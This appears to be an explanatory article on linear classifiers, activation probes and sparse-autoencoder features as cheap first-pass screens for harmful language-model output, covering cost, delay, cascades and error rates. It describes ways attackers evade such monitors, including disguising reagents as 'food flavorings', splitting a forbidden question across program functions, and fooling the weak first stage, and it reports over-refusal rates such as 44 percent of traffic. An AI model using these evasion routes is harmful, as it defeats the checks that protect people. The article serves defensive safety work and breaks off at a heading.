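# Linear classifiers as a first-pass screen for harmful AI outputs: speed, sparse features and accuracy

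## What is a linear classifier, and what does a first-pass screen have to do?

A linear classifier sorts items into two classes by adding up weighted features of each item and comparing the total with a fixed number. Email providers have used linear classifiers for decades to separate spam from ordinary mail. More recently, AI companies have used them to monitor large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, for requests and answers that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

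Companies also train the models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts worded so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current training methods are not robust enough to be the only defence, so a separate monitor is needed. Running a second, equally capable language model on every conversation could double the bill, whereas a weighted sum adds almost nothing to it. The proposal is therefore to use the weighted sum as a first-pass screen, which scores all traffic and sends whatever looks suspicious to a slower, more accurate monitor.

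### Where a monitor can look, and what a flag can trigger

A language model takes in a prompt and produces its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually streaming the text to the user as it goes. A monitor can score the prompt before the response begins. Kramár and colleagues score only the prompt, looking for requests for help with cyberattacks.

A screen can also score the output while the model is producing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic with one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. After every token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete response would be harmful, and the system cut the stream once that estimate passed a threshold. The code that acts on the classifier's scores matters as much as the classifier. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack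 an early version, one of them seemed to have beaten it completely, until the researchers traced the success to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after a flag.

Scoring the prompt and output separately can miss harm that an attacker spreads across both. Some attackers told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which makes the answer look innocent to anyone who has not read the prompt. Others scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. A classifier that scores the prompt and response together, as one exchange, should catch more of these attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs by letting people attack both. The separate classifiers let through 13 serious attacks in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier let through 2 in 226,000, a little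 under half the rate. The size of the gain is uncertain because 2 is a small count and the two systems were guarding different Claude models.

When a classifier flags a request or an answer, the system can block it, reroute it or escalate it. Blocking means refusing the request or cutting off the answer. Anthropic uses rerouting for flagged cybersecurity requests on most interfaces, sending them to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to the system card for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). OpenAI describes a form of escalation in the system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026), where classifiers pause the stream while a separate check decides whether the content is really harmful, and the text then resumes or stops for good. Each of these responses inconveniences users when the flag is wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that safety checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate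 work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### The weighted sum

Write the features of an item as a list of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The classifier holds one weight for each feature, w = (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ), and a single constant b, the bias. Its score is

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score s into a number p between 0 and 1, which can be read as an estimated probability of harm. The classifier flags the item if p exceeds a threshold τ. Because p always increases with s, this is the same as flagging items whose score exceeds a fixed value. Items exactly at the threshold lie on a straight line when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane, when there are more.

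Suppose a toy classifier counts three words in a prompt, with invented weights of 1.2 for "synthesize", 2.0 for "precursor" and −1.5 for "homework", and a bias of −3. A prompt that contains "synthesize" once and "precursor" twice scores 1.2 + 4.0 − 3 = 2.2, so p is about 0.90. A prompt that contains each of the three words once scores 1.2 + 2.0 − 1.5 − 3 = −1.3, so p is about 0.21. The classifier flags only the first prompt when τ is 0.5, and both when τ is 0.2. Anyone can get the first prompt past the 0.5 threshold by adding "homework" twice, which lowers its score to −0.8 without changing the request.

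Logistic regression, the usual training method, learns the weights from examples that someone has labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0). The loss is −log p for each harmful example and −log(1 − p) for each harmless one, and training adjusts w and b to make the total small. For a single example, each weight changes by a small step size times (y − p)xᵢ. If the second toy prompt was in fact harmful, y − p is 0.79, and a step size of 0.1 raises the bias and all three weights by 0.079, which lifts p from 0.21 to 0.27. The weights settle after many thousands of examples. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that, because the problem is convex, training cannot get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that is better than its near neighbours but not the best overall.

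### Three kinds of features

The toy example used word counts, the oldest choice of features. A fuller version has one feature for every word in a vocabulary of perhaps tens of thousands, and often one for every n-gram, a run of n consecutive words, so that "kill the process" can carry a different weight from "kill" alone. Any one text contains only a few of these, so the features are sparse, meaning that nearly all are zero. A person can read the weights directly. But the counts capture only a text's wording, so a paraphrase, a translation or a simple cipher can replace every word the classifier has a weight for.

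Activations are the vectors of numbers that a language model computes for each token at each layer. They are dense, meaning that almost every entry is nonzero, and a single entry seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. They are useful to a classifier because they already encode much of the text's meaning. A small classifier trained on activations is called a probe. The simplest linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested takes the activations from one layer, computes w·x for each token and averages the results over the prompt. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* joins the activations of all layers into one long vector and produces a score at every token, so it can run while the answer streams. Because activation patterns differ between models, a probe is specific to the model it was trained on, and OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each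 model.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to combine the advantages of both. It is a small extra network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. It is trained to keep enough information to reconstruct the original vector while using few nonzero entries. Many of the resulting features respond to a recognizable topic or style, so a weight on one of them can be about as easy to interpret as a weight on a word. Cunningham and colleagues list several earlier attempts to build classifiers on such features. The rewriting step is nonlinear, so a straight boundary among SAE features need not be straight among the original activations.

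### Counting errors when harm is rare

A classifier can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches, or one minus the false negative rate. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Unlike the other measures, it depends on how common harmful items are in the traffic.

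Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and ten of them are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. On an average day this happens:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

So there are about a thousand false alarms for nine or ten catches, and precision is 9.5/1,009.5, or just under 1 percent. A lower false positive rate would help, but it would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before even half the flags were correct. Better recall hardly helps, because a classifier that caught all ten would still have a precision of about 1 percent. Overall accuracy is misleading here, since this classifier is right 99.9 percent of the time and one that never flagged anything would be right 99.999 percent of the time.

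The ten harmful exchanges are invented, but the error rates are in a realistic range. When Cunningham and colleagues compare their classifiers, they set each one to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI reports that the whole GPT-5.6 monitoring system has a recall of 94.8 percent in biology and 80.6 percent in cybersecurity on deliberately difficult test sets. Harm is rare in the example, and in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study of prompt screening, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also assume in their cost calculations that harmful inputs make up a negligible share of real traffic. For similar reasons, they measure how much a classifier catches only at false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent. The table matters when reading benchmark results, because the classifier in the example would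 have a precision of 99.9 percent on a test set that is half harmful.

### Why a screen that escalates can afford more mistakes

If every flag means a refusal, the classifier in the example turns away a thousand innocent users a day. With a looser threshold that raises the false positive rate to 5 percent, it turns away 50,000, which no company could sustain for long. Sharma and colleagues tuned the early version of their system to be hard to break, and it refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, a rate they call impractically high.

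If a flag only triggers a closer look, the same 50,000 false alarms use some computing time and perhaps cause a short pause. This is the idea of a cascade, in which a more compute-intensive classifier checks only what the first-pass screen escalates. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares it to passing a doubtful case to a manager. When Cunningham and colleagues ran a cascade on live traffic, a linear probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the whole system marked 0.05 percent for refusal. At those rates, a million exchanges a day would lead to about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals.

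One of OpenAI's first-stage classifiers for GPT-5.6 checks only whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity, not whether it is harmful. It passes every message on those topics to a language model trained to apply the safety policy. A topic filter would have a very high false positive rate as a harm detector, since it also flags harmless questions from biology students. It is still a sensible first stage, because the language model then checks the messages it flags.

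A first-pass screen can tolerate false alarms but not misses, because the second stage can overturn a false alarm but never receives an exchange that the screen let pass. The threshold should therefore be low and recall high, with as high a false positive rate as the budget for second-stage checks allows. Misses are a real worry in adversarial settings, as Cunningham and colleagues note in their 2025 study, because an attacker who can make the weak first-stage model confident that a prompt is safe never has to get past the strong one.

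Kramár and colleagues use a variant with two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's classification as harmless below the lower threshold and as harmful above the upper one, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. This saves some language model checks on the clearest cases, but it also means the probe can flag a case without a second check, so the upper threshold has to meet the stricter standard of a screen that blocks.

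### From spam filters to probes

Linear classifiers and cascades are both old ideas. Many early spam filters used naive Bayes, a method that multiplies the evidence from each word in a message. Taking logarithms turns that product into a weighted sum of word counts. Kramár and colleagues trace their cascade to a 2001 paper by Paul Viola and Michael Jones, whose face detector ruled out most of an image with tests that needed very little computation before examining the rest more closely.

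Probes began as a research tool. To learn what each layer of an image-recognition network contributes, Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on each layer's features without altering the network itself. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block of layers they measured, and it rarely rose in between. Deep networks, in other words, rearrange information until a straight boundary can separate it. Safety probes rely on this property, though nobody was proposing that use at the time.

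Anthropic's first safeguards of this family took an approach that needed more compute. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, had language models generate training examples from it, and fine-tuned other language models on those examples to act as classifiers. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attacks on the early version, no participant got detailed answers to all ten test questions. A later version that refused less often cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It also added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones. Anthropic described this rise as not statistically significant, but if the estimate is accurate, it would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations.

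Their output classifier already used a single linear layer to turn activations into a score, but the activations came from a separate fine-tuned language model, which used nearly all the compute. The 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues instead applied the linear layer to the activations of the guarded model, which had to compute them anyway. On prompts about biological weapons, the better of these probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier that needed 2 percent as much compute as the guarded model, although nobody had yet attacked the probes directly. By January 2026 Anthropic had tried a probe on the live traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this time scoring whole exchanges, in the cascade that refused 0.05 percent. The probe can account for little of the drop from the earlier 0.38 percent, because Cunningham and colleagues also report 0.073 percent for their own rebuilt version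 of the older design. Google put probes into Gemini at about the same time, and OpenAI introduced its activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 that summer.

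## How much computation and delay does a linear screen save?

Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimate that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with a smaller language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds about 25 percent to the cost of running Sonnet. A weighted sum avoids nearly all of that cost, but a linear screen also needs features to use as inputs. The model already computes some features during its normal work, while others take as much arithmetic as a small language model.

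### The arithmetic of a probe

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A weighted sum of n features takes n multiplications and about n additions, or about 2n operations. If a model has L layers and each produces d numbers per token, a probe that reads all of them has Ld features and takes about 2Ld operations per token. A language model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, because it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition.

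*Constitutional Classifiers++* applies both formulas to Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model, it uses L = 46 and d = 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

Those values of L and d are wrong. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), on Google's developer blog, lists 62 layers of width 5,376. The number 4,096 also appears there, as the combined size of the attention queries in each layer, which may be the source of the mistake. With the correct values, the probe needs 2 × 62 × 5,376, or about 667,000, operations per token, 77 percent more than the paper's figure. The separate classifier still needs 12,000 times as many, so the conclusion holds. The guarded model uses about 54 billion operations per token, and the probe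 adds roughly 0.001 percent. The 2N formula also leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, so the real gap is wider on long conversations.

A probe on a single layer of the same model would need only 10,752 operations. Even a probe on all layers needs so little computation that accuracy and memory matter more than arithmetic in deciding how many layers to read. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on all layers missed about 1.4 percent of a set of recorded attacks, and probes on fewer layers did worse. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Ant Group, found much less benefit from reading more layers. Its probe is not linear, because it includes an attention block. Beyond three layers, its detection of unsafe responses barely improved, while memory use and delay kept rising.

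Most of the saving comes from reusing activations rather than from using a linear classifier. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini passes each token's activations through a small neural network before weighing the tokens against one another, yet they estimate that it uses less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model classifier. The network's layers are 100 units wide. On activations as wide as Gemma's, the first layer would need about 1.1 million operations per token, which is a hundred times as many as a one-layer linear probe but still a tiny fraction of 8 billion. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to choose a linear probe over a small nonlinear one.

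### Sparse does not always mean cheap

A screen that uses word counts takes less computation than any probe because it can skip the features that are zero. The program starts from the bias, looks up each word's weight in a table and adds it to the total. A 200-word prompt takes 200 lookups and 200 additions, however large the vocabulary is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, every prompt has 50,000 features, and a weighted sum over all of them would take 100,000 operations. Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well adds only 199 lookups and 199 additions for the 200-word prompt. The screen doesn't need a language model or a graphics processor (GPU), so it can finish before the model has started on the prompt.

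SAE features are sparse too, but finding out which ones are zero requires running the SAE's encoder, the half that produces the features. The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a row of d weights for each of its m features, which takes 2md operations per token. With activations of width 4,096 and 131,072 features, one encoder on one layer needs about 1.07 billion operations per token, as many as a language model with half a billion parameters. Encoders on eight layers would need more than the 4-billion-parameter classifier that the screen is meant to replace.

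A classifier that uses only a few features can avoid most of this work. Training can include a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the server can then delete the encoder rows for the features with zero weight. If 100 features remain, the encoder needs 2 × 100 × 4,096 operations, or about 0.8 million, which is in the same range as an all-layer probe.

Whether the shortcut works depends on the type of SAE. In a ReLU SAE, the value of feature i is

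fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + cᵢ),

where h is the activation vector, wᵢ is the feature's own row of weights and cᵢ is a constant. No other feature appears in the formula, so deleting the other 130,972 rows leaves fᵢ unchanged. The same is true of variants that give each feature its own threshold in place of zero.

A TopK SAE computes wᵢ·h + cᵢ for every feature, keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and one of the 100 chosen features scores 2.5. It keeps its value if the two highest scores among all the other features are 3.0 and 1.0, but becomes zero if they are 3.0 and 2.8. The server therefore has to score all 131,072 features to get the values of the chosen 100. An engineer could replace the ranking with a fixed cut-off, but the feature values would then differ somewhat from those the classifier was trained on, so the classifier would need retesting and perhaps retraining.

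| What runs | Formula | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | one addition per word | about 1 |
| Linear probe, one layer of Gemma 3 27B | 2d | 10,752 |
| Linear probe, all layers of Gemma 3 27B | 2Ld | 667,000 |
| 100 chosen features of a ReLU SAE, d = 4,096 | 2 × 100 × d | 819,000 |
| Full SAE encoder, 131,072 features, d = 4,096 | 2md | 1.07 billion |
| Separate classifier with 4 billion parameters | 2N | 8 billion |

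*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds monitors that combine a handful of SAE features with logic gates instead of a weighted sum. Computing each feature takes the same amount of computation for either kind of classifier. On a server running Gemma 2 9B, a classifier that stores the full 16,384-feature encoder for one layer takes up about 118 megabytes. One that stores only the encoder rows it uses, 265 on average, would take up about 1.9 megabytes.

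They then ran up to 1,000 monitors at once inside vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. When the monitors read every token at all 42 layers, those with full SAE encoders or small neural networks cut the server's throughput to between 66 and 81 percent of normal. They also took up memory that the server uses to store its record of earlier tokens, leaving room for fewer or shorter conversations. Logistic regression on raw activations kept 95 to 96 percent of throughput, and the logic-gate monitors kept 97 to 98 percent. Many of the monitors had random or synthetic contents, so this part of the study measures only speed, not accuracy. Spanioli and David also used only one model and one type of GPU.

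### Delay

A language model produces each token with a forward pass, one run through all its layers. The activations exist by the end of that pass, so a probe can score the token almost at once. A separate classifier has to run its own forward pass over the new text. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it therefore lags behind a streaming answer by at least one pass. The provider can either hold each token until the classifier has scored it, or send it immediately and risk releasing a little harmful text before the stream stops.

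Prompts are easier to screen without delaying the answer, because a small separate classifier can process the prompt at the same time as the guarded model and finish before that model produces its first token. The classifier still uses extra computation.

Probes add very little delay in direct measurements. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) timed linear probes on all layers of six models. These probes predict whether a model needs an outside tool to answer a question, but the timing should be similar for detecting harm, since a weighted sum takes the same time whatever it detects. The probes added 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds per prompt, while the model typically took 10 to 100 milliseconds to read the prompt. The largest probe had 11 times as many inputs as the smallest but took less than twice as long, which suggests that most of the time goes to fixed overheads, such as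 fetching the activations, rather than to the weighted sum.

*SingProbe Technical Report* covers a harder case, in which a probe runs throughout a long answer on a busy server. With 8,192-token prompts, 1,024-token answers and up to 32 requests at a time, the probe increased the time between tokens by less than 0.5 percent. Running it on the prompt as well increased the time to the first token by about 1 to 2 percent, although at some load levels the measurements varied by more than that between rounds. A linear probe needs less computation than this one, so it should add no more delay on the same server.

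A separate classifier also needs memory for its own weights. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model with probes attached used 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes of GPU memory. Putting a separate guard model in front of it raised the total to 8.0 to 22.8 gigabytes. The upper figure comes from a guard with 8 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the model it guarded, so a company with a very large model would save less than this comparison suggests.

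### Costs that the operation count leaves out

The operation count assumes that the activations are already available. Serving systems often don't make them available, because engineers have optimized the software only to produce text quickly. Researchers usually read activations with hooks, small functions that run whenever a layer finishes. Sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) has to turn off CUDA graphs, one of vLLM's main optimizations, before its hooks will work. CUDA graphs let the GPU replay a recorded sequence of steps without waiting for separate instructions for each step. A probe that adds almost no arithmetic could therefore slow down the whole model if engineers attach it carelessly.

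Tools for capturing activations are improving. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that captures them with CUDA graphs left on, and reports that this slows decoding only slightly. Each model and task needs a configuration file that specifies what to capture and where. A business that rents a model through an ordinary text interface can't use such tools because it doesn't receive the activations, so it has to rely on word counts or a separate classifier.

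Probes also need replacing whenever the model changes. Ant Group's team trained a separate version of SingProbe for each of 29 open models. SAEs are harder to replace, since each layer usually needs its own encoder, and training one takes much more work than training a probe. A word-count filter or a separate text classifier can be reused with the next model unchanged.

Training also takes storage. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that the activations for one 96-token sample, from 32 layers of width 4,096, fill 24 megabytes. At that rate, a training set of 70,000 prompts averaging 1,000 tokens would need about 18 terabytes. Keeping one layer would cut this to about 0.6 terabytes, and keeping only each prompt's average activation vector at that layer would cut it to about 0.6 gigabytes.

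Whether to store activations therefore depends on the probe. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer and recommend saving its activations to disk, because this let them try new probe designs quickly without running Gemini again. They note that *Constitutional Classifiers++*, whose probe reads many layers, recommends regenerating activations during training instead. Long prompts make training expensive even with a single layer. Some of the Gemini prompts ran to a million tokens, and training an attention probe on them cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory and the team had to keep moving them in and out. A company pays this cost each time it trains or retrains a probe, not for each conversation.

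### Anthropic's 2025 comparison

Operation counts don't measure how well a classifier performs for the computation it uses. The most direct comparison comes from a 2025 study in which Cunningham and colleagues trained classifiers that use little computation and classifiers that use much more on the same data, then ranked them by both computation and detection. All of them screened only prompts, for two reasons. A prompt classifier reads exactly the same text as the guarded model, so the two can share computation, and prompts make up most of the tokens a service processes.

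The training data consisted of about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons and half harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts, following a constitution like the one in Anthropic's earlier system. The researchers then disguised some of them with jailbreak templates, ciphers, other languages and similar methods.

The guarded model, which the study labels XL, was the largest of a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models. Four smaller models from the family, L, M, S and XS, served as dedicated classifiers and needed about 25, 9, 2 and 0.6 percent as much computation to run as XL. The researchers also turned XL into a classifier, as a computationally intensive upper benchmark. They compared all these classifiers with two methods that reuse XL's computation.

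The first was a linear probe, in three versions:

- The mean probe averages the activations over all tokens of the prompt and scores the average.
- The moving-average probe uses weights trained in the same way, but scores every token separately. After each token it updates a running score, half of which comes from the new token and half from the previous running score. The highest value reached becomes the verdict.
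- The suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the activations at the last token of that question. XL has to process the extra text, so this version costs more.

The second method retrained only a copy of XL's last layer. The copy branches off from the rest of the model and learns to answer the same added question with "harmful" or "not", while the original layer still produces ordinary text. Retraining the classifier therefore doesn't affect the model's normal behaviour.

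The researchers tested on about 6,500 harmful prompts. About 4,000 were dangerous biology questions, disguised in ways that included some not used in the classifiers' training. The other 2,500 came from people attacking Anthropic's earlier classifiers, and an output classifier had flagged the answers to these prompts as harmful. Many of the harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that sound dangerous but are not, so false positive rates on this test should be higher than on ordinary traffic.

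The results use a measure called log-space AUROC. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the classifier's threshold changes. Ordinary AUROC gives very little weight to the low false positive rates that matter in deployment. The log-space version covers only false positive rates from 0.1 to 10 percent and puts them on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as the range from 1 to 10 percent. For example, if a classifier catches 60 percent of harmful prompts throughout the lower range and 90 percent throughout the upper one, its average recall is 75 percent on the logarithmic scale but 87 percent on an ordinary scale, which would hide its weakness at low false positive rates.

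The table lists the classifiers from strongest to weakest on this measure.

| Classifier | Added computation, as % of the guarded model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| XL, fully retrained | 100 | best |
| XL, one layer retrained | 4.25 (illustrative) | close to XL, about level with L |
| L | 25 | |
| M | 9 | |
| Suffix probe | 3 | between M and S |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1 (illustrative) | about level with the suffix probe |
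| S | 2 | |
| XS | 0.6 | |
| Mean probe | 0.1 (illustrative) | below XS |

The moving-average probe outperformed a dedicated classifier that used 20 times as much computation. The mean probe, which differs only in how it combines the tokens, did worse than every dedicated classifier, because averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. The single retrained layer matched a classifier that used about six times as much computation, and retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain.

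Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models secret, so the figures marked as illustrative are assumptions. The figures for the probes are probably too high, because the Gemma calculation gives about 0.001 percent for a probe on every layer, and these probes read only one layer.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried each cheap classifier as the first stage of a cascade, with the fully retrained XL as the second. The cost of such a system is

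C = C₁ + f·C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. With the moving-average probe and f = 5 percent, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.1 percent of the guarded model's cost. With the retrained layer it is 9.25 percent. Both cut the cost of screening more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. The retrained layer generally did better when there was money for it, and the probe did best when the budget was below 5 percent.

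At some settings the cascade did slightly better than XL alone, probably because the two stages make different mistakes, and the first stage therefore removes more of XL's false alarms than of its correct detections. The result comes from a fixed set of prompts, so it may not hold against attackers who target the weaker stage.

The ranking could change if attackers targeted these classifiers directly. The 2,500 human-written attack prompts were aimed at other models, and their writers did not know that these classifiers existed. The researchers warn that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers against targeted attacks, partly because a probe depends on the activations of the model under attack. The dedicated classifiers could also improve. Each was trained on an amount of data proportional to its size. A company that planned to run a small classifier on all its traffic could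 afford to train it for much longer, which would narrow the probe's lead.

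## Do sparse features make a linear screen more accurate or easier to check?

Researchers have hoped that sparse features would make a classifier more accurate and help people see why it flagged an output. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features take far more computation to produce than word counts, so they would need to bring a clear benefit to justify their use.

### What word counts pick up

Most word-count classifiers adjust the counts before weighting them, usually with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). This multiplies a word's count in a text by log(N/n), where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word. If 9,500 of 10,000 training prompts contain "the" and 20 contain "precursor", each "the" in a new prompt adds 0.05 to its feature and each "precursor" adds 6.2, so common words contribute little. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*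 (2026) uses TF-IDF features for up to 20,000 single words and word pairs. According to the paper, these features should catch obvious attack wording, such as role-play templates and orders to ignore earlier instructions, but not capture the meaning of a sentence in context.

fastText, a text classifier that Facebook released in 2016, gives each word a short vector of numbers, averages the vectors over the text and applies a linear classifier to the average. The weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums, so each word still adds a fixed amount to the score, divided by the length of the text. The advantage is that fastText can start from vectors learned on a much larger body of text, in which words with similar uses have similar vectors. A word that never appeared in the labelled examples can then still get a sensible weight.

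Reading the weights often exposes a weakness. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) lists the words that best separated harmful model outputs from refusals and harmless answers, as sorted by Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3. The harmful list includes "phishing", "rootkit" and "deepfake". The harmless list includes "cannot", which is common in refusals, but also "cooking", "solar" and "ingredients", which only indicate a topic. A classifier with these weights would rate an answer as less harmful if it presented a chemical synthesis as a recipe. Attackers got similar answers by writing about "food flavorings".

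Context also causes errors in the other direction, when harmless text contains harmful-sounding words. N-grams such as "kill the process" help only if they appear in enough of the training texts. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a small neural guard that takes context into account outperforms the much larger Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, a test set built around harmless prompts of this kind. The small guard has an F1 score of 92.91 out of 100, where F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low.

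Paraphrases and translations are harder still, because the score then depends on the bias and on whatever familiar words remain.

### Word counts against guard models

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for screening prompts. They trained several classifiers on TF-IDF features from nine public collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests. Some were support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with a different loss from logistic regression. The best was LightGBM, a nonlinear classifier that combines many decision trees. When training and test prompts came from the same collections, its F1 score was within one percentage point of that of Gemma-2B, a small language model fine-tuned for the task. A support vector machine cost a forty-fifth as much per request as the cheapest fine-tuned language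 model.

When they trained on four collections and tested on the other five, however, every TF-IDF classifier had an F1 score below 0.43 out of 1. Because 97 percent of that test set was harmful, flagging everything would have scored 0.98, and a score of 0.43 means catching only about 27 percent of the attacks. The training collections are full of elaborate jailbreak templates, while some of the test collections, such as AdvBench, consist of plainly worded harmful requests. Little of the wording a classifier learns from the templates appears in those requests.

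A cascade would not have escalated most of these misses, because the classifiers confidently labelled 72 percent of the unfamiliar attacks harmless. When Majhi and colleagues sent 20 percent of these prompts to a neural second stage, the whole system's F1 score rose only from 0.435 to 0.573.

Classifiers using word counts did better on crudely disguised prompts. LightGBM beat the fine-tuned Gemma-2B by more than 26 points on prompts with digits in place of letters, misspellings and invisible characters. Some of the TF-IDF classifiers count runs of three to five characters, which misspellings affect less than whole words. The disguised data also included a training set, so the classifiers may have learned the disguises from it.

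Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared word counts with other features by training each classifier on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. They added Llama Guard 3 as an outside reference. On new prompts of the same kind, TF-IDF with logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, meaning that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 96% to 98% of the time. The probes and Llama Guard 3 were nearly perfect.

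They then tested on 2,248 prompts reworded to look like the opposite class. The harmful ones used slang, dialect, persuasive excuses or jailbreak wrappers, and some of the harmless ones contained violent-sounding words. For each of 15 language models, they set every classifier's threshold so that the classifier flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5 percent. The table gives the median results.

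| Classifier | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embeddings with logistic regression | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |

Sentence embeddings are vectors that a separate small language model produces to summarize a text. The word-count classifier caught about three-quarters as many harmful prompts as the linear probe did. All four classifiers missed most of the harmful prompts, so this test is much harder than ordinary traffic.

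Monitors that use activations aren't always more accurate than word counts. Mishra and colleagues also tested Latent Guard, an earlier monitor that checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or the average for harmless ones. With the same training data, its AUROC was only 0.65, well below that of word counts.

### How an SAE produces features, and how a probe selects a few

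An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector h into features f₁, f₂, …, fₘ, as described earlier. Its other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild h from them. Each feature has a direction vᵢ, which is a vector as long as h, and the reconstruction is

ĥ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ + a,

where a is a constant vector. Training adjusts both halves to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),

which is the standard loss as given in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second adds a cost for every unit of feature activity, so the SAE does best when it describes each activation vector with only a few features. Nothing in the loss refers to harm. Labels matter only later, when someone trains a classifier on the features.

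A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses only k of the features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compare each feature's average value on positive examples with its average on negative ones, and keep the k features whose averages differ most, in either direction. A feature that averages 3.0 on harmful prompts and 0.2 on harmless ones would rank above one that averages 1.1 and 1.0. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each chosen feature.

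L1 regularization can select features during training instead. It adds μ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …) to the loss, where βᵢ is the classifier's weight on feature i. This penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so a weight stays nonzero only if it lowers the rest of the loss by more than the penalty adds. The more common L2 regularization penalizes the squares of the weights, so its pull weakens as a weight shrinks. Weights become small but rarely reach zero.

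In the simplest case, where the features don't overlap and the loss is quadratic, L1 subtracts μ from the size of each weight and stops at zero, while L2 divides each weight by 1 + μ. With μ = 0.3, L1 changes weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.2 to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and L2 changes them to 0.92, 0.31 and −0.15.

### Are SAE features more accurate?

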